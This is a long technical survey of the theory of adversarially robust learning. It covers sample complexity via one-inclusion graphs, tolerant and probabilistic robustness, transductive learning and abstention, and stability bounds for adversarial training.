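|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | −1 | +1 | A₁ |
| B₁, A₂ | −1 | −1 | A₂ |
| B₁, B₂ | +1 | −1 | B₁ |
| A₁, B₂ | +1 | +1 | B₂ |

The rule is wrong on exactly one of the two held-out examples in each dataset. No orientation can guarantee fewer errors, because four edges leaving four datasets average one per dataset. A learner that always guessed +1 would be wrong on both examples of {B₁, B₂}.

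### Why no other learner is much better

The proposed learner uses an orientation that minimizes the largest adversarial out-degree. Montasser and colleagues prove that its expected robust risk with 2m − 1 examples is at most four times what any other learner can guarantee with m. For instance, if some learner guarantees a risk of at most 1% with 1,000 examples, this one guarantees at most 4% with 1,999.

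The proof turns an arbitrary competitor into an orientation of the graph for datasets of size 2m. For each dataset, the competitor is trained on m random draws from it. Each example then has some probability of a robust error when the draws miss it. If this probability is below 1/2, the example's edges are directed towards the dataset.

Two neighbouring datasets, joined by an edge, are identical apart from one example, so when the draws miss that example, the competitor trains on the same data in both cases. It then gives the shared point z a single label, which is wrong for one of the datasets, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 1. An example can have an outgoing edge only if its error probability is at least 1/2, so a good competitor produces few outgoing edges. The best orientation does at least as well in the worst case. The factor of 4 is the product of two factors of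 2, one from the cutoff of 1/2 and the other from the probability of at least 1/2 that the draws miss a given example.

Nobody could run this learner on real data, because the graph contains datasets made from every possible image, and the CIFAR-10 format allows more than 10^7,000 images. The learner also needs a complete description of U and has to find, for each new input, every clean image that could have produced it. It is useful because it shows how much data the problem itself requires.

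### The dimension of the pair (H, U)

The graph leads to a dimension, a single number that describes when robust learning is possible. It wasn't obvious that one existed, because in 2019 Ben-David and co-authors had found a learning problem that no dimension of the usual kind characterizes. The dimension D(H, U), or D for short, is the largest m for which the graph of datasets of size m has a finite subgraph where every way of directing the edges gives some dataset an adversarial out-degree of at least m/3.

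In the tiny instance, D is 3. The datasets {A₁, A₁, A₂} and {A₁, A₁, B₂} are neighbours, and the edge between them must leave one of them, giving that dataset an out-degree of 1 = 3/3. Only an example without a partner from the same triple can be ambiguous, so a dataset of m ≥ 4 examples has at most one example with any edges, and its out-degree is below m/3.

Montasser and colleagues prove that H is robustly learnable under U in the realizable setting if and only if D is finite. The required sample size is at least of order D/ε and at most of order

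(D/ε)·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

For the upper bound, when m is just above D, some orientation has out-degrees below m/3, so m − 1 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of 1/3. Boosting, as in the 2019 work, reduces this risk to ε and adds the logarithmic factors to the bound. For the lower bound, Montasser and colleagues show that when m is between 2 and D/2, no learner with m/ε examples can guarantee an expected robust risk below ε/6. In the agnostic setting, they use the 2019 reduction to get an upper bound of order (D/ε²)·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε², so a finite D is the right condition there too.

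D is hard to calculate from its definition, which refers to every orientation of a usually infinite graph, so upper bounds on D often come from known learners. The 2019 learner gives a bound of order d·d\*, and RERM gives one of order v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, both up to logarithmic factors. For linear classifiers with 10 protected features, the graph gives a bound directly. Datasets of more than 30 examples have an orientation with out-degrees of at most 10, so D is at most 30, even though d is infinite.

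### Three conjectures from 2022

Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most of order d, the VC dimension, for every attack. Montasser proved this in August 2026 by analyzing a majority vote of robustly trained classifiers. D can still be far below d for some attacks.

Another conjecture is that a simpler dimension also gives the right sample size for each pair. This "full-degree" dimension is the largest m for which the graph has a finite part where all m examples of every dataset have at least one edge. Its definition doesn't involve orientations, and without an attacker it equals d. Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed the conjecture as an open problem in September 2026.

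The remaining conjecture concerns an older candidate, the robust shattering dimension ρ. It is the largest number of points z₁, …, z_ρ such that the attacker can reach each zᵢ from two clean inputs, one for each label, and for every choice of labels some classifier in H is robustly correct on all the corresponding clean inputs. In the tiny instance, ρ = 2. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues showed that ρ is at most d and that every robust learner needs a sample of order at least ρ/ε. They did not show whether a finite ρ is sufficient. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) uses the lower bound to prove that for one construction, where ρ is infinite, no robust risk below 1/2 is achievable.

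In 2022 they conjectured that ρ isn't sufficient, and that D can be arbitrarily large while ρ stays bounded. Robust shattering corresponds to a cube in the graph, which for m = 2 is a ring of four datasets. But a ring of eight, formed by alternately changing the first and second examples, also has full degree without being a cube. Brukhim and co-authors showed in 2022 that a similar difference matters in learning with many labels, where the dimension based on cubes fails to characterize learnability. Montasser repeated the conjecture in his 2023 thesis. The 2026 bound doesn't settle it, but implies that d must grow at least in proportion to D in any family of examples that proves it.

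### Fewer labels with unlabeled data

All these sample sizes count labeled examples, which usually cost more than unlabeled ones. In ordinary learning, unlabeled data can't greatly reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case, but Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) prove in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that it can in robust learning.

The relevant dimension, dᵤ, is the largest number of inputs whose entire perturbation sets H can label in every possible way. It is at most ρ, and the gap can be infinite. For example, ρ is infinite when there are infinitely many triples in which the attacker can reach zᵢ from both Aᵢ and Bᵢ. But every classifier labels Aᵢ +1 and Bᵢ −1, so no perturbation set can be labeled entirely +1 by one classifier and entirely −1 by another, and dᵤ = 0. The learner already knows the label of every clean input in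 this example, so it only needs to find out which of Aᵢ and Bᵢ occurs in the data, and unlabeled examples are enough for that. A less artificial example is linear classifiers on the unit ball with an attacker that can move inputs by a distance γ. There dᵤ is 1/γ², which is 100 for γ = 0.1, while d is p + 1 and can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose first that the learner knows exactly which clean inputs can occur. In the realizable setting, it can discard every classifier that gives two different labels within the perturbation set of any such input. The remaining classifiers have the same robust and ordinary error on these inputs, and their VC dimension is at most dᵤ. An ordinary learner, even a proper one, then needs only about dᵤ/ε labels.

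When the learner has only a sample of unlabeled inputs, the method of Attias and colleagues first treats each classifier in H as undefined wherever it isn't constant on U(x), which lowers the VC dimension to dᵤ. It then uses the labeled data to find a predictor with ordinary error of at most ε/3. This predictor may have a high robust risk, so it is used only to label the unlabeled sample. Finally, the method runs an agnostic robust learner on the newly labeled data. The perfect classifier in H has a robust risk of at most ε/3 under the new labels, the agnostic learner adds at most ε/3, and the wrong labels add at most another ε/3.

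The method needs on the order of (dᵤ/ε)·log²(dᵤ/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε labels. With the 2019 learner in the second step, it needs on the order of d·d\*/ε unlabeled examples, up to logarithms, and any better agnostic learner lowers that number. The total number of examples, labeled and unlabeled, can't fall below order ρ/ε, so the method only reduces how many of them need labels. It also has to be improper in general, because the 2019 proof that proper learners can fail still works with unlabeled examples.

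The saving is smaller when no classifier in H is perfect. With about dᵤ/ε² labels, up to logarithms, the method reaches a robust risk of 3·OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest robust risk in H. To reach OPT + ε, a learner needs at least order ρ/ε² labels, even if it knows the distribution of inputs. Attias and colleagues also show that a number of labels proportional to dᵤ can't, in general, guarantee a robust risk below 3/2 times OPT. For OPT = 10%, the best guarantee with so few labels is therefore between about 15% and 30%, and they don't determine where in that range it falls.

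## 2020–2025: Easier versions of the goal

While the known sample sizes for arbitrary attacks could still be exponential in d, several groups changed the goal. Some compared the learner with a competitor that faces a slightly stronger attack, or ignored alterations that rarely occur. Others gave the learner its test inputs in advance or let it decline to answer. Most of these changes made the sample size linear in d, and several of the learners need only one run of RERM.

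### Tolerance

Anyone who chooses an attack radius r chooses it somewhat arbitrarily, because nobody knows exactly how large a "small" change to an image is. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argue that there is then little point in competing with the best classifier at exactly that radius. In their tolerant version of the problem, the attacker can still move an input by at most r, but the benchmark is the best classifier at the larger radius (1+γ)r. If R_r denotes the robust risk at radius r, the learner must reach

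R_r(ĥ) ≤ inf R_{(1+γ)r}(h) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. With r = 8 and γ = 0.25, for example, the benchmark faces changes of up to 10. If the best classifier in H has a robust risk of 10% at radius 8 and 13% at radius 10, the learner only has to reach 13% + ε.

The concession can be much larger than that. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely inputs on a line, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1, and the attacker can move each by any distance below 1. The threshold at 0 has zero robust risk. But if the attacker can move them by 1.1, it can move both to 0, and every classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2. A tolerant learner with γ = 0.1 therefore meets its goal here even if it is wrong half the time.

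Ashtiani and colleagues' first learner resembles methods that people already use:

1. Replace each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1+γ)r around it.
2. Train an ordinary learner on the altered sample.
3. For a new input z, return the label that the trained classifier gives to most of the ball of radius γr around z.

To see why this works, take any z within distance r of a clean input x. The small ball around z lies inside the large ball around x and takes up a fraction 1/(1+1/γ)^p of its volume. If the trained classifier errs on at most a third of that fraction of the large ball, it errs on at most a third of every such small ball. The smoothed classifier is then right on all of U(x). So the ordinary learner needs an error of at most ε/(3(1+1/γ)^p), which takes a sample of order

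(1+1/γ)^p · (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

This is linear in d but exponential in p. With γ = 0.1, the first factor is 121 for p = 2 and about 26 billion for p = 10. The proof also assumes that some classifier in H has zero robust risk at the larger radius.

Without tolerance, the method can fail. In the example with two inputs, when the attack radius is 1, only the threshold at exactly 0 is robust. A random alteration has zero probability of landing on 0 and revealing that threshold.

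Ashtiani and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on p by combining smoothing with boosting. The error of a boosted vote falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so about p·log(1+1/γ) + log m rounds are enough to make it tiny on the large ball around every training example. Each voter can be rebuilt from about d training examples, and sample compression gives a sample size of order

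(d·p·log(1+1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε

up to logarithmic factors, with ε² in place of ε in the agnostic setting. The 2019 learner needed the dual dimension because its vote had to be right at every single alteration. Here the vote can be wrong in small regions, since smoothing corrects them, and d\* doesn't appear.

### When tolerant RERM works

Both of these learners are improper in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtain a proper learner by restricting the class. They call a class regular if there is some radius such that, for every classifier in the class and every point, the classifier gives a single label to some ball of that radius containing the point, not necessarily at its centre. Halfspaces and classifiers with sufficiently smooth boundaries are regular. The class from the 2019 impossibility proof is not regular, because its private points are isolated.

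Their learner, TolRERM, works for arbitrary perturbation sets, so it measures tolerance as a distance t instead of a ratio. It draws a random distance of at most t, enlarges every perturbation set by that distance, and runs RERM once. If no perturbation set has a diameter above D, a sample of order

d·p·log(pD/(εδt))/ε²

is enough, even in the agnostic setting. This covers bounded halfspaces, for which every proper learner can fail without tolerance.

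The proof replaces each enlarged perturbation set with a finite grid. When a regular classifier errs at some point of U(x), it errs on a whole ball containing that point, and a fine enough grid has a point in that ball. The attack can therefore be treated as having only k alterations per input, where k is roughly (D/(εδt))^p. Since the sample size for finite perturbation sets depends on log k, p enters only as a multiplicative factor.

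The learner needs a procedure that solves RERM for the enlarged sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a learner that could only draw random points from each U(x) might need on the order of (D/t)^p draws.

### The "almost proper" learner of 2025

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, drop the regularity condition by adding a smoothing step after RERM. In the realizable setting, where some classifier in H has zero robust risk at radius (1+γ)r, the whole learner is:

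1. Run RERM on the training sample with attack radius (1+γ)r, and call the result ĥ.
2. For a new input z, return the label that ĥ gives to most of the ball of radius γr around z.

Up to logarithmic factors, it needs a sample of order

(d·(log d + p·log(1+1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The proof again replaces the attack with a finite set of points. If the smoothed classifier errs at some z in U(x), then ĥ errs on at least half of the small ball around z, and so on a fraction of at least 1/(2(1+1/γ)^p) of the large ball around x. By ordinary VC theory, each large ball contains a set of about d·(1+1/γ)^p points that meets every region of at least this volume on which a classifier in H can err. So whenever the smoothed classifier makes a robust error, ĥ errs on one of these points. RERM with finitely many alterations per input generalizes, so ĥ rarely errs on them. The learner never has to find these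 points, because they are used only in the proof.

For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues use a grid with a point within distance γr of every input. RERM checks only the grid points in each large ball, and a new input gets the label ĥ gives to the nearest grid point. This requires a sample of order (d·p·(log(1+1/γ) + log p) + log(1/δ))/ε², again up to logarithms.

They call these learners almost proper. The final classifier is usually outside H, but it comes from slightly moving the decision boundary of a single member of H. The earlier compression learner returns a smoothed vote of many members.

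The factor p makes the tolerant bound large for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with γ = 0.1, p·ln(1+1/γ) is about 7,400. Without any tolerance, counting the possible alterations at r = 8 gives ln k ≈ 8,700. The tolerant bound is hardly better, as expected, since a tolerance of 0.8 is smaller than one step in pixel value.

### Why the last step can't be removed

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, even with tolerance, ĥ itself is not good enough in general. For any radius r and any upper limit on γ, they construct a class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn tolerantly, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls and the sample size may depend on p.

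A modified version of the 2019 construction gives each classifier an infinite sequence of private points, instead of a single one, near each input where it should err. For input x, the points are x + r/q, x + r/q², x + r/q³ and so on, where q is a prime assigned only to that classifier. Powers of different primes never coincide, so no two classifiers share a private point, and d remains 1.

Because the sequence converges to x, the classifier makes errors arbitrarily close to x. Its robust loss is therefore the same at radius r and radius (1+γ)r, so comparing the learner with a competitor at the larger radius doesn't make learning easier. The rest of the 2019 argument applies unchanged. Smoothing solves the problem because the private points have no volume and can't affect a majority over a ball.

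### What remains of the advantage of tolerance

In August 2026 Montasser proved that order d/ε examples are enough in the realizable setting without any tolerance. This bound contains neither p nor γ, so tolerance no longer gives a smaller sample size. But Montasser's learner returns a vote of several robustly trained classifiers, while the 2025 learner runs RERM once and returns something very close to a member of H. TolRERM is fully proper for regular classes. The tolerant results are therefore still more relevant than Montasser's bound for someone who can run adversarial training only once and accepts a slightly weaker benchmark.

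Tolerance also simplifies learning from unlabeled data. Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM on the unlabeled inputs once for each possible labeling, keep the classifiers that make no robust errors on their labeling, and use the labeled examples only to choose among them. The Sauer lemma limits the number of candidates, so the number of labels needed grows logarithmically with d. The method avoids the compression schemes and one-inclusion graphs of the earlier approach, but it is slow because n unlabeled inputs have 2ⁿ possible labelings.

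### Disregarding rare alterations

Another way to weaken the goal is to measure how many alterations fool the classifier instead of whether any does. Let q be the probability that h mislabels a random alteration of x, such as a uniformly chosen point of U(x). People reduce the average of q over the data when they add randomly altered copies to a training set. The robust loss can be 1 even if q = 0.

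Raman, Subedi and Tewari study losses between these extremes in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022). The most natural one, which Robey and co-authors introduced in 2022, counts an example as an error if q exceeds a fixed level ρ, such as 1%. Raman and colleagues show that for every ρ below 1 there is a class with d ≤ 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss, even when the perturbation sets are balls and the alterations are uniformly random.

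In their construction, all classifiers mislabel a common region of probability exactly ρ around each input. Each classifier also has small private regions, which replace the private points used in 2019. The common region alone leaves the loss at 0, but adding a private region of any size raises it to 1. The robust losses then follow the same patterns as in 2019, but the errors now occupy a positive volume.

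The difficulty comes from the jump at ρ. If the loss is a function of q whose slope is at most L, ordinary ERM on that loss learns every class of finite VC dimension, with a sample of order

(d·L²·log(L/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

The proof uses uniform convergence. For any alteration rule fixed in advance, H can't correlate with random signs any better than it can without an attacker. Averaging over random alterations doesn't increase this correlation, and applying a function of slope L multiplies it by at most L.

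The bound gets worse as the loss min(q/ρ, 1) approaches the worst case. This loss has slope 1/ρ, so at ρ = 1% the L² factor in the bound is 10,000 times its value for the average-case loss q. The bound must grow without limit as ρ approaches 0, because proper learning can fail for the robust loss.

### Sandwich uniform convergence

Raman and colleagues use these well-behaved losses to obtain a guarantee for RERM itself. Suppose a loss M lies between two others, so that A ≤ M ≤ B for every classifier and example, and uniform convergence holds for M. Let ĥ minimize the average of B on the training sample, and let h\* have the lowest true average of B. Then, with high probability,

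true A of ĥ ≤ true M of ĥ ≤ training M of ĥ + ε/2 ≤ training B of ĥ + ε/2 ≤ training B of h\* + ε/2 ≤ true B of h\* + ε.

Only the second step needs uniform convergence, and only for M. The last step needs just an ordinary estimate for the single classifier h\*. M only has to exist, so nobody needs to compute it.

To apply this to RERM, let B be the robust loss, M = min(q/ρ, 1), and A the loss that is 1 when q > ρ. If no alteration fools h, all three are 0, and if more than a fraction ρ do, all three are 1. So for every class of finite VC dimension, a sample of order

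(d·log(1/(ρε))/ρ² + log(1/δ))/ε²

ensures that RERM returns a classifier with q > ρ on at most a fraction OPT + ε of future examples, where OPT is the lowest robust risk in H. Applying the lemma to two levels ρ\* < ρ shows that a proper learner can also reach level ρ if its competitor has to satisfy the stricter level ρ\*. The factor 1/ρ² then becomes 1/(ρ − ρ\*)².

This is about the most that the old justification of adversarial training supports for an arbitrary class. It is consistent with the 2019 theorem. In the class with private points, RERM may return a classifier that an attacker can fool almost everywhere, but a random alteration almost never hits a private point, so q = 0.

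Unfortunately, a small q can say very little about an attacker. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs whose weights all have the same absolute value w, and let each input change by up to r. Independent random changes move the weighted sum by a typical amount of

r·w·√(3,072/3) = 32·r·w.

If an example lies 96·r·w from the boundary, which is three standard deviations of the random change in the sum, random changes fool the classifier only about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who shifts every number in the worst direction can move the sum by up to 3,072·r·w, so they need only one thirty-second of the permitted change to reach the boundary.

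Since 2026, the RERM bound has had no advantage in sample size either. A classifier that makes no robust error on an example has q = 0 there, so Montasser's guarantee of order d/ε implies the probabilistic one for every ρ in the realizable setting. The older result still matters because it covers a single, proper RERM call, which is closer to how people train networks adversarially.

Raman and colleagues also use the sandwich lemma to prove a guarantee for a version of tolerant RERM that doesn't need TolRERM's random distance, under a condition similar to regularity. The lemma applies to the 2025 learner too. Let A be the robust loss of the smoothed classifier at radius r, M the loss of h on the finite set of points from the proof, and B the robust loss of h at radius (1+γ)r. The lemma then shows that RERM followed by smoothing also works in the agnostic setting, where Ashtiani and colleagues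 used a grid.

### Test inputs that arrive in advance

So far the learner has had to fix its classifier before the attacker acts. In transductive learning, the learner receives a batch of unlabeled test inputs along with the training sample and only has to label that batch. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, let the attacker alter every test input before the learner receives the batch. The attacker may also alter the training inputs, but not their labels.

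Suppose the attacker can move each input by up to r. The learner sees only the altered inputs, but it knows that each clean one lies within r of what it sees. It therefore looks for a classifier h in H with two properties:

- On the whole ball of radius r around each training input, h gives the correct label.
- On the whole ball of radius r around each test input, h gives a single label, whichever it is.

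Such an h exists if some classifier in H makes no robust errors at radius 2r, because each ball lies within 2r of the corresponding clean input. The classifier h also gives each clean input the same label as its altered version, even though the learner never sees the clean input.

This reduces the problem to ordinary learning on clean data. With m training and m test inputs, H can label the 2m clean inputs in only about (2m)^d ways. All 2m come from the same distribution, so the chance that a given labeling is right on the whole training half and wrong on more than εm inputs in the test half is at most 2^(−εm). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the altered test inputs is therefore at most

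(d·log₂(2m) + log₂(1/δ))/m.

With d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is 1.5%. If no classifier in H is perfect at radius 2r, the error is at most twice the lowest robust risk at that radius, plus a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/m).

Montasser and colleagues suggest imitating this with neural networks by adversarially training a network both to fit the labeled examples and to give a constant label around each unlabeled test input.

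In ordinary learning, a transductive learner can also classify a single input by mixing it into a batch of held-out training inputs. This fails when an attacker can alter the input, because the altered input can't be swapped with the others. The ordinary one-inclusion rule fails for the same reason. In the example above, the guarantee allows 150 errors in a batch of 10,000. If an attacker always fooled the learner on one chosen input, that would be only one error per batch, well within the limit.

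In 2021 a bound linear in d was a large improvement on the bounds known in the inductive setting. The 2026 results now give a linear bound there against the same attack, without doubling the radius for the competitor, and the 2026 learners can also label a batch, one input at a time. The transductive method still has the advantages that it uses only one classifier from H and tolerates altered training inputs, whereas the 2026 guarantees assume clean ones.

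### Learning with the option to decline

All the learners above rely on some limit on the attacker. Without one, a learner that must always answer can't learn even intervals on a line. Suppose the training sample has positive examples from 2 to 5 and negative ones below 1 and above 8. An attacker can submit only points between 5 and 8, where the sample doesn't determine the right label because an interval that fits it could end anywhere in that gap.

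*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner decline to label an input. The learner receives a labeled sample from a distribution P and a batch of unlabeled test inputs, which an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner may have chosen. For every class of finite VC dimension, the learner is guaranteed to have a low error rate on the test inputs and to rarely refuse inputs from P. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, no such guarantee existed before, even for intervals. The learner is efficient given an ordinary ERM procedure.

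*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) combines errors and refusals in one measure by counting each refusal as a fixed loss c. If an attacker corrupts a fraction s of the test inputs, the average loss is at most s·c plus a term of order d/m, up to logarithms. With c = 0.1 and a fifth of the inputs corrupted, s·c is 2%, which is the loss from refusing exactly the corrupted inputs. The learner therefore does almost as well as if those inputs were marked in advance.

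The 2026 results don't replace this approach, because RERM requires a perturbation map and this learner doesn't. The 2021 learners for unknown perturbation sets didn't need a description of U either, but they had to be able to query an attacker. But a learner that can decline offers less protection against small changes, since it may refuse to label a slightly altered panda that a robust learner would have to recognize.

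## 2021–2026: Guarantees from the stability of the training procedure

Uniform convergence covers every classifier in H, but a guarantee is only needed for the one network that adversarial training returns. Algorithmic stability is a way to prove such a guarantee. If replacing a single training example barely changes the losses of the trained network, its average loss on the training data is close to its average loss on new data. Since 2021, several groups have applied this idea to adversarial training. They found that the inner maximization makes training less stable, and designed modified procedures that are as stable as ordinary training under some assumptions about the loss.

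### Why a stable procedure generalizes

Let A(S) be the weights that a training procedure returns on the sample S. Let F(θ; x, y) be the worst-case surrogate loss of the network with weights θ, that is, the highest loss at any z in U(x). The procedure is uniformly stable with parameter u if

average of [ F(A(S); x, y) − F(A(S′); x, y) ] ≤ u

for every example (x, y) and all samples S and S′ of size m that differ in one example. The average is over the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples.

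To see why this bounds the generalization gap, draw a sample S with examples e₁, …, eₘ and one further example e. Let Sᵢ be the sample S with eᵢ replaced by e. The expected test loss is the expected value of F(A(S); e), and the expected training loss on the i-th example is that of F(A(S); eᵢ). Since e and eᵢ come independently from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes nothing, so the latter also equals the expected value of F(A(Sᵢ); e). Hence

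expected test loss − expected training loss = average over i of E[ F(A(S); e) − F(A(Sᵢ); e) ] ≤ u.

For example, suppose a learner estimates a number between 0 and 1 by the average of m observations, and its loss is the absolute error. Replacing one observation moves the average by at most 1/m, so u = 1/m.

The class H doesn't appear in this argument, so stability can apply where uniform convergence does not, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes. In the first class with private points, two versions of RERM differ in stability even though both solve RERM on the same data. One returns the classifier that errs near every input missing from the sample. Replacing an example can then raise the robust loss on it from 0 to 1, so u = 1. The other always returns the classifier without private points, so u = 0.

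This bound holds on average over samples. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, use a version that holds with probability close to 1 − δ but has logarithmic factors and an extra term of order √(log(1/δ)/m). *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that uniform stability is hard to compute because it refers to all possible samples and test examples. On-average stability, a weaker definition, replaces these worst cases with averages over the data distribution and is enough for the derivation above.

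### What a kink in the loss does to gradient descent

Hardt and co-authors showed in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is stable when the loss is smooth. For a loss that is convex in the weights, they assume that its slope is at most L and that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two weight vectors. They then compare two training runs that make the same random choices on samples differing in one example.

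Most steps use an example that both samples share. If the step size α is at most 2/β, such a step can't drive the two runs apart. On the function βw²/2, for instance, it multiplies the distance between them by |1 − αβ|, which is at most 1. With probability 1/m, a step uses the example that differs, and the distance then grows by at most 2αL. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2LαT/m. Since the slope of the loss is at most L, this gives

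u ≤ 2L²αT/m,

the form in which *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states the result. With L = 1, α = 0.01, m = 50,000 and 100,000 steps, the bound is 0.04.

An attacker can put a kink in the loss even if the ordinary loss is smooth. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, the clean input is 0, the correct answer is 1, and the attacker can move the input by up to r. The squared loss on the clean input is 1 for every w. The attacker chooses −r when w is positive and r when w is negative, so the worst-case loss is (1 + r|w|)². The slope of this loss jumps from −2r to 2r as w increases through 0.

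If r = 0.1, α = 0.1 and two runs have weights 0.001 and −0.001, one gradient step moves the weights to −0.019 and 0.019. The distance between the runs grows from 0.002 to 0.038, even though both used the same example. A loss with kinks can therefore separate the runs at any step, rather than only at one step in m as with a smooth loss.

Xing and colleagues found such kinks in linear regression where the weights are close to zero and where the model fits an example almost exactly, so that the attacker has no preferred direction. If the attacker can change every coordinate by up to r, the worst-case loss contains the sum of the absolute weights and has far more kinks.

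### Bounds in terms of radius, steps and sample size

Xing and colleagues apply a bound that Bassily and co-authors had proved in 2020 for convex losses with kinks. The expected distance between the two runs is at most of order

Lα√T + LαT/m.

They also construct a smooth convex loss and an attack for which the distance is at least of order α√T + αT/m once T ≥ m, so the first term is unavoidable in general and more data doesn't reduce it. Taking m² steps of size m^(−3/2) still brings both terms down to order 1/√m. For m = 50,000 that would mean 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes over the data, which Xing and colleagues call impractical.

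Their upper bound doesn't contain the attack radius, so it stays the same when r shrinks to zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, correct this by measuring how large the kinks are. Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most G times that distance. The worst alterations of x for two different weight vectors both lie within r of x, so they are at most 2r apart. The gradients of the worst-case loss at θ₁ and θ₂ therefore differ by at most

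β·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2Gr.

The last term is the largest possible jump at a kink. Each step can now increase the distance between the runs by up to 2Grα, whichever example it uses. For a convex loss and α ≤ 1/β, the generalization gap is then at most

(2LGr + 2L²/m)·αT.

For r = 0, this is the bound for ordinary training. For r > 0, the first term grows with the radius and the number of steps, and again doesn't shrink with m. Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order Grα√T + LαT/m on the distance between the runs for some functions with kinks of this size. Ignoring constants, the new upper bound is smaller than the one without r only while √T is below L/(Gr), so it is looser for very long training.

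Adding the error of the optimizer shows when to stop training. If B is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, the total excess loss is at most

(2LGr + 2L²/m)·αT + B²/(αT) + L²α.

The first term rises with T and the second falls. Their sum is smallest at T = B/(α√(2LGr + 2L²/m)), where the bound is 2B√(2LGr + 2L²/m) + L²α. Nobody knows L, G and B for a real network, so Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping time with held-out data. Even with unlimited data and tiny steps, the bound stays at 2B√(2LGr). Returning the average of the weight vectors from all steps halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on the training loss unchanged.

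This matches the general pattern of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy starts to fall on test data while still rising on training data. Xiao and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a constant step size and radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per pixel value. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The decline was close to linear in T at radius 2 and closer to √T at large radii. The agreement is only suggestive, because an upper bound on the gap doesn't imply that the gap is large, and the network's loss isn't convex.

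Other papers have extended the analysis. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the worst case over samples with an average over the data distribution. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) considers convex losses when several computers train together in a decentralized network, and its bound again grows with the attack strength and the number of steps. *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, under attacks on both the nodes and the links between them.

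### Training procedures that restore stability

Since the kinks occupy only small regions of the weight space, a little noise can keep training away from them. Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and the input before each attack and gradient step. They analyze linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss on Gaussian inputs. The noise multiplies the term α√T in their bound by √q + 1/√m, where q is the probability of landing in a region where the gradient changes too abruptly. If q tends to zero as m grows, so does this factor. They prove a similar result for two-layer networks, but only when training changes just the hidden layer and keeps its weights close to their initial values.

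Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, remove the extra term by smoothing the training objective instead. They introduce a second weight vector v and minimize

R̂(w) + (λ/2)·‖w − v‖²

over both w and v, where R̂(w) is the average worst-case loss on the training sample. This has the same solutions as the original problem, because setting v = w makes the penalty vanish. The procedure, ME-A, alternates between two steps:

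1. Keep v fixed and run an ordinary method such as SGD on w for a number of steps, with the penalty included.
2. Move v part of the way towards w, by the rule v ← v + αλ(w − v).

For a given v, let M(v) be the lowest value that step 1 can reach. This function is called the Moreau envelope, and it has no kinks even if R̂ does. For example, if R̂(w) = |w|, then M(v) is λv²/2 when |v| ≤ 1/λ and |v| − 1/(2λ) otherwise, so a parabola replaces the kink at zero.

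Both steps are stable when the loss is convex. Replacing one example changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2L/m, and the penalty adds a curvature of λ, so the solution of step 1 moves by at most 2L/(λm). Step 2 is a gradient step on M, which is convex and smooth, so by itself it doesn't increase the distance between two runs. It multiplies the change in w by αλ, which cancels the λ and adds at most 2Lα/m to the distance per round. After T rounds the gap is at most 2L²αT/m, if step 1 is solved accurately enough.

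| Training with a convex loss and constant step size | Order of the bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | L²αT/m |
| Adversarial training, Xing and colleagues | L²α√T + L²αT/m |
| Adversarial training, Xiao and colleagues (2022) | LGrαT + L²αT/m |
| ME-A, Xiao and colleagues (2024) | L²αT/m |

An older method smooths the loss of each example separately. It needs on the order of m^4.5 steps to become stable, compared with m² for ME-A, and it would have to store a separate network for each example.

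The same idea works for some non-convex losses. If the ordinary loss is smooth, its downward curvature has some limit l. Adding (l/2)·‖w‖² makes it convex at every alteration, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. A penalty with λ > l therefore makes step 1 a convex problem again. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the gap is at most of order

L²T^q / (min(l, λ − l)·m)

for some q < 1, while the known bound for SGD has an additional term of order L·T^q·r. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this condition still falls short of deep networks. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks even without an attacker, and l is unknown in practice.

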